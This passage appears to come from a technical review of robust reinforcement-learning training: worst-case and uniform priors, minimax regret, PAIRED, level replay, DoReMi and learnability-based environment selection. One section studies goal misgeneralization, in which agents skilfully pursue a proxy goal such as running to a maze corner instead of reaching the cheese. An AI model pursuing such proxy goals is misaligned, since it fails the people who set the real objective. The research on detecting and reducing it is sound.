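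Here, unlike in the ε-net argument, the distance affects which policy to choose, because training can favour policies that lose little when the environment changes. In the ε-net argument, the designer subtracts the same allowance for every policy.

Extra training environments also affect the two approaches differently. With a worst-case prior, each environment is one the agent might face, so adding another can lower the guaranteed utility but never raise it. Zhang and colleagues treat each source as evidence about a single target. Every source gives a valid lower bound, so the designer can keep the highest, and adding a misleading source does no harm. One of their two methods keeps the highest bound separately for each state and action.

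One experiment used a robot that can search for empty cans or wait for someone to bring it one. A failed search drains the battery and incurs a large penalty. Searching succeeds 85–90% of the time in the source environments but only 10% of the time in the target environment. The non-robust methods learned to search and did badly in the target, while the pessimistic methods learned to wait. The designers had set Γ to 0.8, which is just enough to cover a drop in the success rate from 90% to 10%.

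With a smaller Γ, the target could have fallen outside the allowed range, and the lower bound might have been false. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting Γ to its maximum of 1 when the designer has no information about the distance. The lower bound then holds, but every transition function is allowed, so the designer can no longer learn anything about the target's behaviour from the source environments. They acknowledge that ordinary domain randomisation can do better than their method when the designer's information about the distance is inaccurate.

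## Do worst-case priors beat uniform priors in controlled tests?

A designer who can't check the assumptions behind a guarantee has to rely on experiments. The most relevant ones train one agent on a worst-case prior and another on a uniform prior, then compare the two under other conditions. Kleine Buening and colleagues did this with small artificial environments, and Villin and colleagues with unfamiliar teammates. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

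### How far the worst prior is from uniform

Kleine Buening and colleagues began with Bernoulli bandits, where each option, or "arm", gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and otherwise gives 0. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for less. A perfect Bayesian agent is fairly easy to compute in this problem because always pulling the arm with the highest Gittins index is Bayes-optimal, and this index is a score that depends only on the arm's own results.

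Each arm's success probability had its own beta prior, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and gets narrower as a + b grows. Beta(1, 1) is uniform. In one set of tests, Kleine Buening and colleagues fixed the first arm's prior, for example at Beta(4, 2), and varied the second arm's. The agent's Bayesian regret was high when the two means were roughly equal, and it seemed to peak when the priors were identical. Less informative priors also led to more regret.

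When all the parameters could vary, the worst prior for two arms and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This is close to uniform, with a 26% chance that an arm's success probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under a uniform prior. With more arms or a higher discount factor, the parameters increase, so the worst prior puts less weight on extreme probabilities.

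The extreme cases suggest why. If a and b are both close to 0, almost every arm either always gives a reward or never does, so one pull is enough to tell which. With two arms, the agent then loses a single reward about a quarter of the time. If a and b are equal and very large, both arms give a reward about half the time, so the choice hardly matters. The worst prior is in between, where the arms differ enough to matter but take several pulls to tell apart. A more patient agent can spend more pulls on telling them apart, so the arms have to be more alike for its regret to be high. In the earlier example of a single choice, the agent had no chance to learn, and regret was highest as the parameters shrank towards zero.

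The bandit experiment compares priors, not trained policies. But it suggests that a uniform prior can be nearly the worst case in one problem and further from it in another, with no obvious way for the designer to tell the two cases apart.

### Small sets of random environments

The next experiments used environments with random transition probabilities and five-step episodes, which are short enough to compute optimal policies exactly. In the two-environment task described earlier, the policies' regrets differed little in absolute terms. The plotted regrets range from 0 to about 0.3, and a single reward is worth 1.

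Kleine Buening and colleagues also plotted posterior sampling, which here guesses one environment at random from the prior and acts on that guess. Suppose environment 1 has probability p, and acting on the wrong guess costs r₁ in environment 1 and r₂ in environment 2. The agent guesses wrongly with probability 1 − p in environment 1 and p in environment 2, so its Bayesian regret is

p(1 − p)(r₁ + r₂).

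With two environments, the regret of posterior sampling is always highest at p = 1/2, so the uniform prior is the worst-case prior for that method. In the two-environment example with policies A and B, posterior sampling has a regret of 3.5 under the uniform prior. The Bayes-optimal policy has a regret of 2 under the same prior, and its regret is highest at p = 2/7. The worst prior for one learning method may therefore be fairly easy for another.

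For a larger comparison, Kleine Buening and colleagues generated five sets of 16 environments. In each set they computed the minimax regret policy and the Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform prior, then measured each policy's highest Bayesian regret over all priors on those 16 environments. They report that the minimax policy's highest regret was significantly lower.

The minimax regret policy has the lowest worst-case regret by definition, so a correct calculation can't show the uniform policy doing better on that measure. The comparison is a useful check that the algorithm works, and it shows that the two policies differ on environments that nobody designed to separate them. But each policy was tested on the same 16 environments that defined it, so the result isn't evidence about transfer to other environments.

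### Six priors over five-state environments

The last experiment in the 2023 paper comes closer to a test of transfer. The environments had five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, and the opponent adjusted a Dirichlet-product prior by gradient descent-ascent. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared three adaptive policies:

- the approximate minimax regret policy,
- a best response to the uniform prior,
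- a best response to the worst-case prior that the search had found.

They tested each on six priors. Four were the uniform prior, the worst-case prior and two blends of them. The fifth was roughly uniform over deterministic environments, in which each action has only one possible result. The sixth put all its weight on Chain, a standard five-state test environment.

The minimax policy was the most robust of the three across all six priors taken together. Including the best response to the worst-case prior was a good design choice because it separates the effect of the prior from the effect of solving the whole game. The result agrees with the earlier argument that finding the worst-case prior and training on it is not enough.

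The priors over deterministic environments and Chain are the most informative about transfer, because a Dirichlet product gives zero probability to Chain and zero total probability to the 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) deterministic environments of this size. Training can sample environments close to these, but never exactly these. However, the test environments had the same states, actions and rewards as the training ones, and six priors are a small sample for a claim about robustness in general. Jorge (2023), in *Priors and uncertainty in reinforcement learning*, a thesis that includes the paper, describes the finding as robustness to "prior misspecification", meaning training on the wrong prior. That seems to me more accurate than calling it domain transfer.

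### Unfamiliar partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Villin and colleagues used exact calculations for the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so neither sampling noise nor a weak neural network could affect the scores. Of the nine training partners, one always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random. The others reacted to the agent, for example by copying its last move or doing the opposite. A tenth scenario paired the agent with a copy of itself. The test used the 512 new partners described earlier, whose chance of cooperating is always within 0.25 of a training partner's.

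Besides uniform training, the comparison included self-play, where the agent trains only with copies of itself, and fictitious play, where it trains with earlier versions of itself.

| Policy | Training: average | Training: lowest | Training: highest regret | Test: average | Test: lowest | Test: highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
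| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Uniform training | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 | 6.33 | 0.56 | 9.96 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

In training, each of the first three policies scored best on the measure it optimised, as exact optimisation should ensure. In testing, the maximin policy still had the highest worst-case utility, and the minimax regret policy still had the lowest worst-case regret. The maximin policy also overtook the uniformly trained policy on average utility, 8.34 against 8.07. Villin and colleagues conclude that a best response to a population of partners does not ensure the best robustness to new ones.

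Random actions are a surprisingly strong baseline here. They beat self-play and fictitious play on every measure, and their highest regret on the test set is lower than that of uniform training. The maximin policy's highest regret on the test set is much worse than random's, because two copies of the policy defect against each other.

### One scenario explains most of the reversal

I think most of the change in average utility between training and test comes from the scenario with a copy, which counts for a tenth of the training average but is only one of 513 scenarios in the test. The change is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the maximin policy copes better with new behaviour.

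We can check this with a policy that always defects, which is close to what the maximin policy does. It earns 3 with a copy of itself and averages 8.11 with the nine training partners, so its training average over all ten is 7.60. If the copy hardly counted, the policy's average would rise by about 0.5 with the same partners.

The test partners' extra randomness raises the score a little more, because the gains slightly outweigh the losses over the whole population. A partner based on the pure defector now cooperates some of the time, and a defecting agent earns 5 instead of 1 whenever that happens. When a partner based on the pure cooperator defects, the agent earns 1 instead of 5. If the test partners' probabilities are spread evenly over the allowed range, always defecting should average about 8.32 on the test. These two figures, 7.60 and 8.32, are very close to the maximin policy's 7.69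 and 8.34.

Policies that cooperate with their copies lose from the same change. Uniform training produced something close to "cooperate until the partner defects", which earns 12 with a copy. If the trained policy also earns 12, its average over the nine training partners, excluding the copy, is 8.16, compared with 8.21 for the maximin policy. The maximin policy was therefore probably already ahead on those partners, and the reversal would then come from changing the proportions of the scenarios, not from new partners. It shows how much an average depends on the prior behind it, but it's weak evidence about how the policies handle unfamiliar behaviour.

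The worst-case comparison has a similar limitation, because the test partners were new but none was harsher than the pure defector used in training. Partners near the pure defector are at least as cooperative as it is, so the lowest score under uniform training rose from 2.00 in training to 2.48 on the test.

In a single further run, Villin and colleagues varied how much the test partners could differ from the training partners. As the difference grew, uniform training lost the most, while the minimax regret policy's highest regret rose only slightly. The maximin policy's worst case didn't change, but its worst scenario was always the one with its own copy, which involves no unfamiliar partner. The minimax regret policy's small increase in regret is therefore better evidence for transfer.

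### Cooking with strangers

Collaborative Cooking is a much harder test. Two players share a small kitchen, where they must collect tomatoes, cook soup, fetch dishes and deliver the soup without getting in each other's way. Each player sees only the part of the kitchen around it. Every delivery gives both players 20 points.

Villin and colleagues first trained ten background policies to serve as training partners. To make these policies behave differently, they varied the reward's weight on penalties and its weight on the other player's points, which ranged from −0.2 to 1.2 times the weight on the policy's own points. They tested the agents with ten new partners, made the same way from a different random seed, and on ready-made scenarios from Melting Pot, a benchmark suite for agents that interact with unfamiliar agents.

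The main agents were recurrent neural networks, which can adapt to a partner during an episode. Villin and colleagues trained each agent for at most 40 million steps, with three seeds in each of two kitchens. The scores below combine the kitchens, and the ± figures are standard errors over the seeds.

| Partners | Measure | Maximin utility | Minimax regret | Uniform training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
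| Training | Average utility | 266.9 ± 4.3 | 232.0 ± 18.6 | 209.7 ± 23.9 |
| | Lowest utility | 225.3 ± 11.5 | 144.3 ± 14.4 | 96.8 ± 13.4 |
| | Highest regret | 266.0 ± 7.9 | 230.7 ± 28.2 | 357.6 ± 16.1 |
| New | Average utility | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 151.4 ± 19.5 |
| | Lowest utility | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 33.6 ± 5.9 |
| | Highest regret | 266.4 ± 10.1 | 248.2 ± 28.4 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
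| Melting Pot | Average utility | 273.8 ± 4.9 | 206.8 ± 12.6 | 171.8 ± 21.1 |
| | Lowest utility | 224.9 ± 7.1 | 148.7 ± 9.1 | 106.3 ± 9.3 |
| | Highest regret | 118.0 ± 7.1 | 187.1 ± 13.0 | 228.1 ± 5.8 |

Both worst-case methods beat uniform training on all nine measures. With the least suitable new partner, the maximin agent earned the equivalent of about three soups per episode, while the uniformly trained agent earned the equivalent of fewer than two.

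However, the advantage was much smaller with the new partners than with the training partners. The gap in lowest utility fell from 128.5 points to 32.4, and the maximin agent's own lowest utility fell by 71% from 225. The new partners may have been less capable, since a random agent's average utility also fell, from 42.8 to 32.2. Even so, the maximin agent's lowest utility in training greatly overestimated its worst case with new partners.

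With only three seeds, some of the gaps are also uncertain. The 32.4-point gap in lowest utility is about 3.6 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. The 44.3-point gap in average utility with new partners is only about 2.2 times its standard error, so it could plausibly be chance. The standard errors cover only differences between training runs. All the runs used the same ten training partners and the same ten new ones, so we can't tell how much the results would change with different partners.

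The Melting Pot scores are in one way the strongest evidence, because another research team made those partners by a different method. The maximin agent's lowest score with them was more than twice the uniformly trained agent's lowest score. However, these partners seem easier to work with, since the maximin agent averaged slightly more with them than with its training partners.

The remaining baselines are less informative about the choice of prior because none of them trained with the ten training partners. Self-play had a lowest score of 15.7 with those partners and 6.7 with the new ones, and fictitious play had 0.2 and 16.7. These low scores may only show that it helps to practise with somebody else. The same applies to three published Melting Pot baselines, which averaged between 79 and 102 after a billion steps of training in a slightly different setting.

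### More robust, or just better trained?

The most puzzling cooking result is that the maximin agent had a higher average utility with the training partners (266.9) than the uniformly trained agent (209.7). Uniform training optimises exactly this average, and no policy can score higher on it than the Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform prior. The two agents had the same kind of network, so uniform training could have found a policy scoring at least 266.9, but it did not in 40 million steps.

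The comparison is therefore partly between a well-trained agent and a poorly trained one. In the Circuit kitchen, the uniformly trained agent's score stayed close to 0 in at least one scenario. The standard errors also imply that its average score varied more between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 41 points, compared with 7 for maximin training.

Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing prior has an effect similar to curriculum learning, where the order and mix of training tasks are chosen so that an agent learns faster. Uniform training spends an eleventh of its steps, about 3.6 million, on each scenario, whether or not the agent is improving there. The maximin opponent moves weight towards whichever scenario currently has the lowest score, so the agent practises that scenario more until it improves, and then the weight moves on. Villin and colleagues think this also makes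 the agent explore a wider range of behaviour than a fixed mixture would.

If this explanation is right, much of the gain comes from how the prior changes during training, and the worst-case prior at the end may matter less. The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit this view. Exact calculation removed most of the difficulty of learning there, and the usual trade-off returned. The maximin policy had a better worst case (3.00 against 2.00) but a lower training average (7.69 against 8.54). In the cooking game, it showed no such drop in training average.

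For a designer with a fixed training budget, faster learning is a good reason to use the method. But the advantage might shrink with a larger budget, or in comparison with another curriculum that gives extra practice on difficult partners. One test would be to continue uniform training until its scores stop improving. Another would be to train a new agent on a fixed average of the priors that the maximin opponent used. If that agent did as well as the maximin agent, the mixture itself would explain the advantage, and if it did much worse, the changes to the prior during training would explain it.

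Training on regret did worse than training on utility on seven of the nine measures, perhaps because of the rough benchmark estimates mentioned earlier. If the curriculum explanation is right, errors in these estimates would do the most harm with difficult partners, where a short benchmark run is most likely to underestimate the best achievable score and the agent most needs practice. The regret scores in the table also depend on these estimates, so they are less reliable than the utilities. Minimax regret training had lower worst-case regret with both the training partners and the new ones, but the gaps of 35 and 18 points are close to or below their standard errors of about 30.

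## Does the approach work when regret can only be estimated?

So far the designer has had a list of environments and a way to find the best achievable utility in each, but a maze simulator offers neither. A 13 × 13 grid in which any cell can hold a wall has about 10^51 layouts, and solving each one separately would defeat the purpose of training one agent for all of them. In unsupervised environment design, the designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses their values during training. The regret-based methods replace U*(μ) with a quantity they can measure during training, and their success depends heavily on which quantity they use.

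### PAIRED: a second agent as the benchmark

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced both the name of the problem and a method called PAIRED. It trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants, the antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same tasks, and the adversary builds the environments. In the maze experiments, each round goes as follows:

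1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary updates its network to raise this number. The antagonist tries to raise it too, and the protagonist tries to lower it.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents get no reward, and neither does the adversary. The adversary also has a reason to start with easy mazes. An agent that reaches the goal after M of T allowed steps gets a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T. If T is 250 and the protagonist fails, the adversary gets 0.91 when the antagonist needs 25 steps, but only 0.28 when it needs 200. The adversary therefore gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist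 learns to solve that maze, the adversary has to build a harder one.

### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy under two conditions. The three players must be in a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The antagonist and the adversary must also be jointly a best response to the protagonist, so that they can't gain by changing their strategies together. Those two then act as a single opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies.

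Training guarantees neither condition. Gradient updates can circle an equilibrium without reaching it, as they did in the earlier worked example. The two-environment example shows why the theorem also needs the second condition. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist both play A, and the adversary always picks environment 1. The estimated regret is zero. The antagonist would do worse by switching to B in environment 1, and the adversary would gain nothing by switching to environment 2, where both agents would earn 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist's true regret in environment 2 is 4. The estimate would show that regret only if the antagonist and the adversary switched at the same time.

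A Nash equilibrium without coordination guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. This guarantee means little if the antagonist is weak. Dennis and colleagues also tried two variants that used the current best-performing agent as the benchmark, so that the adversary could not coordinate with a fixed partner. Both variants transferred less well than the original but better than training on random mazes.

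### The utility version

Without the antagonist, the adversary can be trained to minimise the protagonist's return. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in 2017. It is the large-scale counterpart of maximin utility and has the same weakness.

Dennis and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated hopping robot, with an adversary that applied extra torque to the robot's joints. They raised the limit on this torque from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached 100%, the utility adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary, with the same torque limit, kept the task feasible.

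The problem also appears when the adversary only selects environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) changed three methods to store low-return mazes instead of high-regret ones. For most training mixtures, about 80% of the stored mazes, like the walled-off maze in the earlier example, had no path to the goal, compared with about 18% of those the standard generator produced. The agents did badly even on ordinary mazes.

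### Level replay: the agent's own predictions as the benchmark

Prioritized Level Replay, from 2021, generates environments at random instead of using an adversary network. It scores each environment and stores the highest-scoring ones to train on again. ("Level" is the video-game word for an environment.) The original score was the size of the errors made by the agent's value network, which predicts the reward the agent will collect from the current point onwards. Jiang's thesis reports that this method significantly narrowed the gap between training and test performance in seven of the 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark.

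Large prediction errors aren't the same as high regret, and the original method had no robustness guarantee. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, tried to supply one. They used two scores that are meant to be closer to regret:

- **Positive value loss** measures how far the agent's results exceeded its predictions, averaged over the steps of an episode. Results below the prediction count as zero.
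- **Maximum Monte Carlo** takes the highest return the agent has ever had in that environment, subtracts the current prediction at each step, and averages the differences.

They also changed level replay so that the agent updates its policy only in environments selected by their scores. In this robust version, newly generated environments serve only to fill the store.

Training on less data sounds like a strange improvement, but it follows from the theory. Suppose a share p of the training comes from a regret-maximising opponent and the rest from random environments, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. At equilibrium, the policy's highest regret is then at most

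v + 2B(1 − p),

where v is the value of the regret game. (The published inequality has its sign reversed, which makes it trivially true, but the proof supports this version.) With p = 0.5, the setting in their experiments, the extra term equals B. The bound is then useless, because regret can't exceed B anyway. If the agent learns only from the opponent's environments, the extra term disappears.

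This argument assumes that the score is the true regret and that training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of convergence. They also note that the store can hold only what the random generator produces, so their method depends completely on the generator.

### DoReMi: a reference model as the benchmark

The same question about mixtures arises for language models, because their training text comes from domains such as web pages, books and computer code. DoReMi, a method from 2023, first trains a small reference model on a default mixture. It then trains a second small model, shifting weight towards the domains where this model's prediction loss most exceeds the reference model's. The resulting weights set the training mixture for a larger model.

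The excess loss stands in for regret. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on forum posts, while the second model has 1.3 and 3.1. DoReMi adds weight to code, where the excess is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for forum posts. An opponent that maximised plain loss would choose forum posts, although much of the loss there may come from unpredictable text. Agarwal and Zhang's argument about unavoidable noise, described earlier, supports DoReMi's choice.

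But the reference model's loss may not be the lowest achievable. If both models have a loss of 2.5 on legal documents and a better mixture could have reached 2.0, the excess is zero but the true regret is 0.5. The method therefore underestimates regret wherever the reference model falls short of the best achievable loss, much as PAIRED does when its antagonist falls short of the best policy.

### How well did the trained agents transfer?

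The first results looked very good for PAIRED. Dennis and colleagues tested agents on human-designed mazes that never appeared in training. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, against 10% for agents trained with a utility adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 18% of trials, and the other two groups never reached it.

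A year later, Jiang and colleagues pointed out that the random mazes in this comparison had at most 25 blocks, while the PAIRED adversary could place 50. When they allowed 50 blocks for both, PAIRED did worse than random training. After about 500 million steps, random training and the replay methods solved almost all the test mazes. Much of PAIRED's original advantage seems to have come from denser mazes, which a designer could also have produced by raising the block limit in the random generator.

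The main comparison used 25 blocks for every method. The figures below are returns after 250 million training steps, averaged over ten runs. The highest possible return is about 1.

| Test maze | Random training | Utility adversary | PAIRED | Original replay | Robust replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
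| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average of all eight test mazes | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Robust replay reached an average of 0.7 after 500 million steps, by which time it had made as many policy updates as the original version had after 250 million. Both replay methods also outperformed the published PAIRED results, which took 3 billion steps.

In a car-racing game, the agents trained on random tracks and then drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust replay again did significantly better than the original version, with half as many policy updates. PAIRED did worse than random training. Its adversary had found simple tracks that suited the antagonist better than the protagonist, and the protagonist learned to drive badly even on easy tracks. The gap between two agents can be large because of a quirk in one of them, and the protagonist then learns little from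 training on that track.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. Later methods replaced the learned adversary by generating environments at random and selecting among them. In 2022, ACCEL added small random edits to the stored environments to create variations of useful ones. More recent work has focused on the scores and on convergence, including the 2025 guarantee by Monette and colleagues described earlier.

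### Do the scores measure regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether the usual scores pick out the right environments. Their main test used a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without collisions, guided only by distance readings from its surroundings. They collected 2,500 layouts, spread evenly by how often the agent solved them, from never to always, and computed the scores for each.

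If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the regret in a solvable layout is one minus the success rate, so a good estimate should fall as the agent improves. But the maximum Monte Carlo score rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly related to whether the agent solved a layout only some of the time, but it varied so much that many layouts the agent had mastered also got high scores.

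As a result, the stores filled up with layouts the agent had already mastered. With the maximum Monte Carlo score, the success rate on stored layouts averaged 84% for level replay (median 98%) and 97% for ACCEL (median 100%). An agent trained with Rutherford and colleagues' own method solved 69% of all randomly generated layouts, which include impossible ones. These figures come from different agents, but training on layouts chosen by score seems to have been easier than training on random ones would have been.

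Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value network causes the problem, because it has to predict success from a very incomplete view. A small constructed example shows how the maximum Monte Carlo score can then go wrong. For simplicity, the example assumes that the prediction stays the same throughout each episode.

| Layout | Success rate | Predicted return | Best return so far | True regret | Score |
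|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The layout with the highest regret gets the lowest score, tied with the impossible one, because the agent's own best result is the only evidence of what is achievable. The mastered layout gets a positive score only because the value network underestimates the agent's return.

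Random rewards cause a further error. Suppose an environment pays 1 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the agent does. The true regret is zero, but the best return so far will soon be 1 and an accurate prediction is 0.5, so the score settles at 0.5. PAIRED has a similar problem because it compares the antagonist's best episode with the protagonist's average. If the antagonist plays four episodes, its best return averages 0.94, and the estimated regret averages 0.44 even when the two agents are identical.

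### Training on what the agent sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues' repair, Sampling For Learnability, dispenses with the value network. It runs the current policy on thousands of random layouts, measures the success rate p in each, and keeps those with the highest value of

p(1 − p).

This product is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always fails or always succeeds. The first factor reflects how often the agent gets a success to learn from, and the second how much room it has to improve. The agent trains on the selected layouts, sometimes mixed with random ones, and the method selects new layouts every few dozen updates. On the robot task, the selected layouts had an average success rate of 59%.

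To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable layouts, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again so that a few unlucky episodes wouldn't distort the result. Their method did better on these worst cases than random training, level replay and ACCEL in both the single-robot task and a standard maze task. All the methods had similar average success over the full set of layouts in the single-robot task. In a version with four robots, the established regret-based methods failed to beat random training, but their method beat all of them.

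Rutherford and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison for minimax regret, using a score that can't be computed in most real problems. They restricted the generator to solvable layouts, where one minus the success rate is close to the true regret, and trained on the layouts with the highest values. The resulting agent did as well as one trained with their own method on both the worst-case layouts and a set of hand-designed ones, which suggests that the poor results came from the estimates and that regret itself is a reasonable target. When the generator could also produce impossible layouts, training on the same score worked badly, because impossible layouts score the same as layouts the agent has yet to solve.

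The repair gives up the minimax guarantee. A solvable layout in which the agent always fails has the highest possible regret but a learnability of zero, so the method does not select it until the agent succeeds there by chance. The score applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns, but in the coin-toss environment that variance is high even though there is nothing to learn. The method also needs many extra trial runs, which is practical when the simulator is very fast. Their worst-case test used layouts from the training generator, so it measures performance in the tail of the training distribution more than transfer beyond it.

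### Rare environments and proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied goal misgeneralization, a transfer failure in which the agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. It might learn to go to the cheese or to go to the corner, and the two behaviours look almost the same in ordinary training mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in deployment, a mouse that learned the proxy goal of reaching the corner will run there skilfully instead of going to the cheese.

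An environment is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable utility for the true goal. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing environments in training and β their share in deployment. All other environments are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

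Their first theorem concerns training on a fixed mixture, with returns between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy gets within ε of the best possible average utility in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best utility there. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing environments and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze in a thousand, always running to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.001.

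They prove in their second theorem that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its utility is within ε of the best on every mixture of the environments, including the deployment mixture. This rules out the misgeneralizing policy of the first theorem whenever ε is at most βC. For example, if all deployment mazes are distinguishing and pursuing the proxy loses more than 0.5 utility in each, it is enough for training to bring the highest regret to within 0.5 of its minimum.

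The proof assumes the agent can see which environment it is in. One policy can then be optimal in every environment, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in every environment, and therefore on every mixture of environments.

The mixture wouldn't matter here if training were perfect, but the two theorems show that it matters when training is imperfect. An average objective allows the remaining errors to be concentrated in rare environments. If the average regret is δ, the average over the distinguishing environments can be as high as δ/α. To guarantee that this is at most 0.1 when α is 0.001, ordinary training would have to reduce the overall average regret to 0.0001. Minimax training aims for the same bound on regret in every environment, however rare.

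When the agent can't see which environment it is in, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest achievable regret on the deployment mixture. In the two-environment example with deployment only in environment 2, g is 20/7. The minimax regret policy earns 8/7 there, 20/7 less than the best policy's 4, so its loss is exactly what the bound allows. Training gives the agent no reason to reduce this loss, a problem discussed in a later section.

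### How rare can the distinguishing environments be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated mazes, each on a 13 × 13 grid. The last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing mazes that random training needed before it generalised correctly.

| Task | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
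| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the third task, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, the mouse should collect all of them. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting extra keys when there are ten keys and only three chests.

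The share of distinguishing mazes in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%. The experiments compared random training with robust replay and ACCEL, each using one of two regret estimates. The first subtracted the agent's recent average return from the best return it had earned in that maze. The second used the true best return, which a separate program calculated. In the keys-and-chests task, the program had to check 21,600 possible orders of collection for each maze, so calculating exact regret can take a lot of computation even in a small game.

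With exact regret, ACCEL generalised well in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 0.001%. At that share, a run of random training in the two cheese tasks goes through about 1.56 million mazes, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing. Random training uses each of these only briefly, whereas ACCEL can store one, make edited copies, and train on them until the regret falls.

In the dish task, random training improved somewhat when Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it to 1.5 billion steps. But at the lowest shares, it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods had after 200 million.

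The regret-based methods also failed in several ways:

- **Too few examples.** Every method except ACCEL with exact regret had a share below which it pursued the proxy goal. Robust replay with estimated regret was the least robust, though in the corner task all the regret-based methods still succeeded at 1%.
- **No examples.** At a share of zero, the methods in the main comparison had nothing to select. ACCEL could succeed only if its edits were able to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, so that it could create distinguishing mazes itself.
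- **Bad estimates.** In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. An agent rarely opens all three chests quickly by luck, so its best result so far understated what was possible. ACCEL's ability to multiply environments made the error worse.
- **Blind spots.** Even some agents that generalised well on average ignored the cheese in particular parts of the maze.

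The keys-and-chests and robot experiments both suggest that the problem lies in estimating regret. In both studies, training on high-regret environments worked when the researchers could calculate regret but became unreliable when they had to estimate it from the agent's own results.

The size of the effect also depends on task design. In the dish task, the agent's input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to encourage it to learn the proxy. With one copy of each, all the methods, including random training, were fairly robust even at low shares. The experiments show that regret-based selection can overcome a strong bias towards a proxy goal, but they don't measure how strong that bias is in other applications.

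The theorem and the experiments also assume that the reward is correct in the rare environments. If the designer's reward function is wrong in some unusual maze, an agent that behaves sensibly there will appear to have high regret. A regret-maximising opponent would choose that maze and train the agent to follow the faulty reward.

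## What changes when the worst case is limited to a set of plausible priors?

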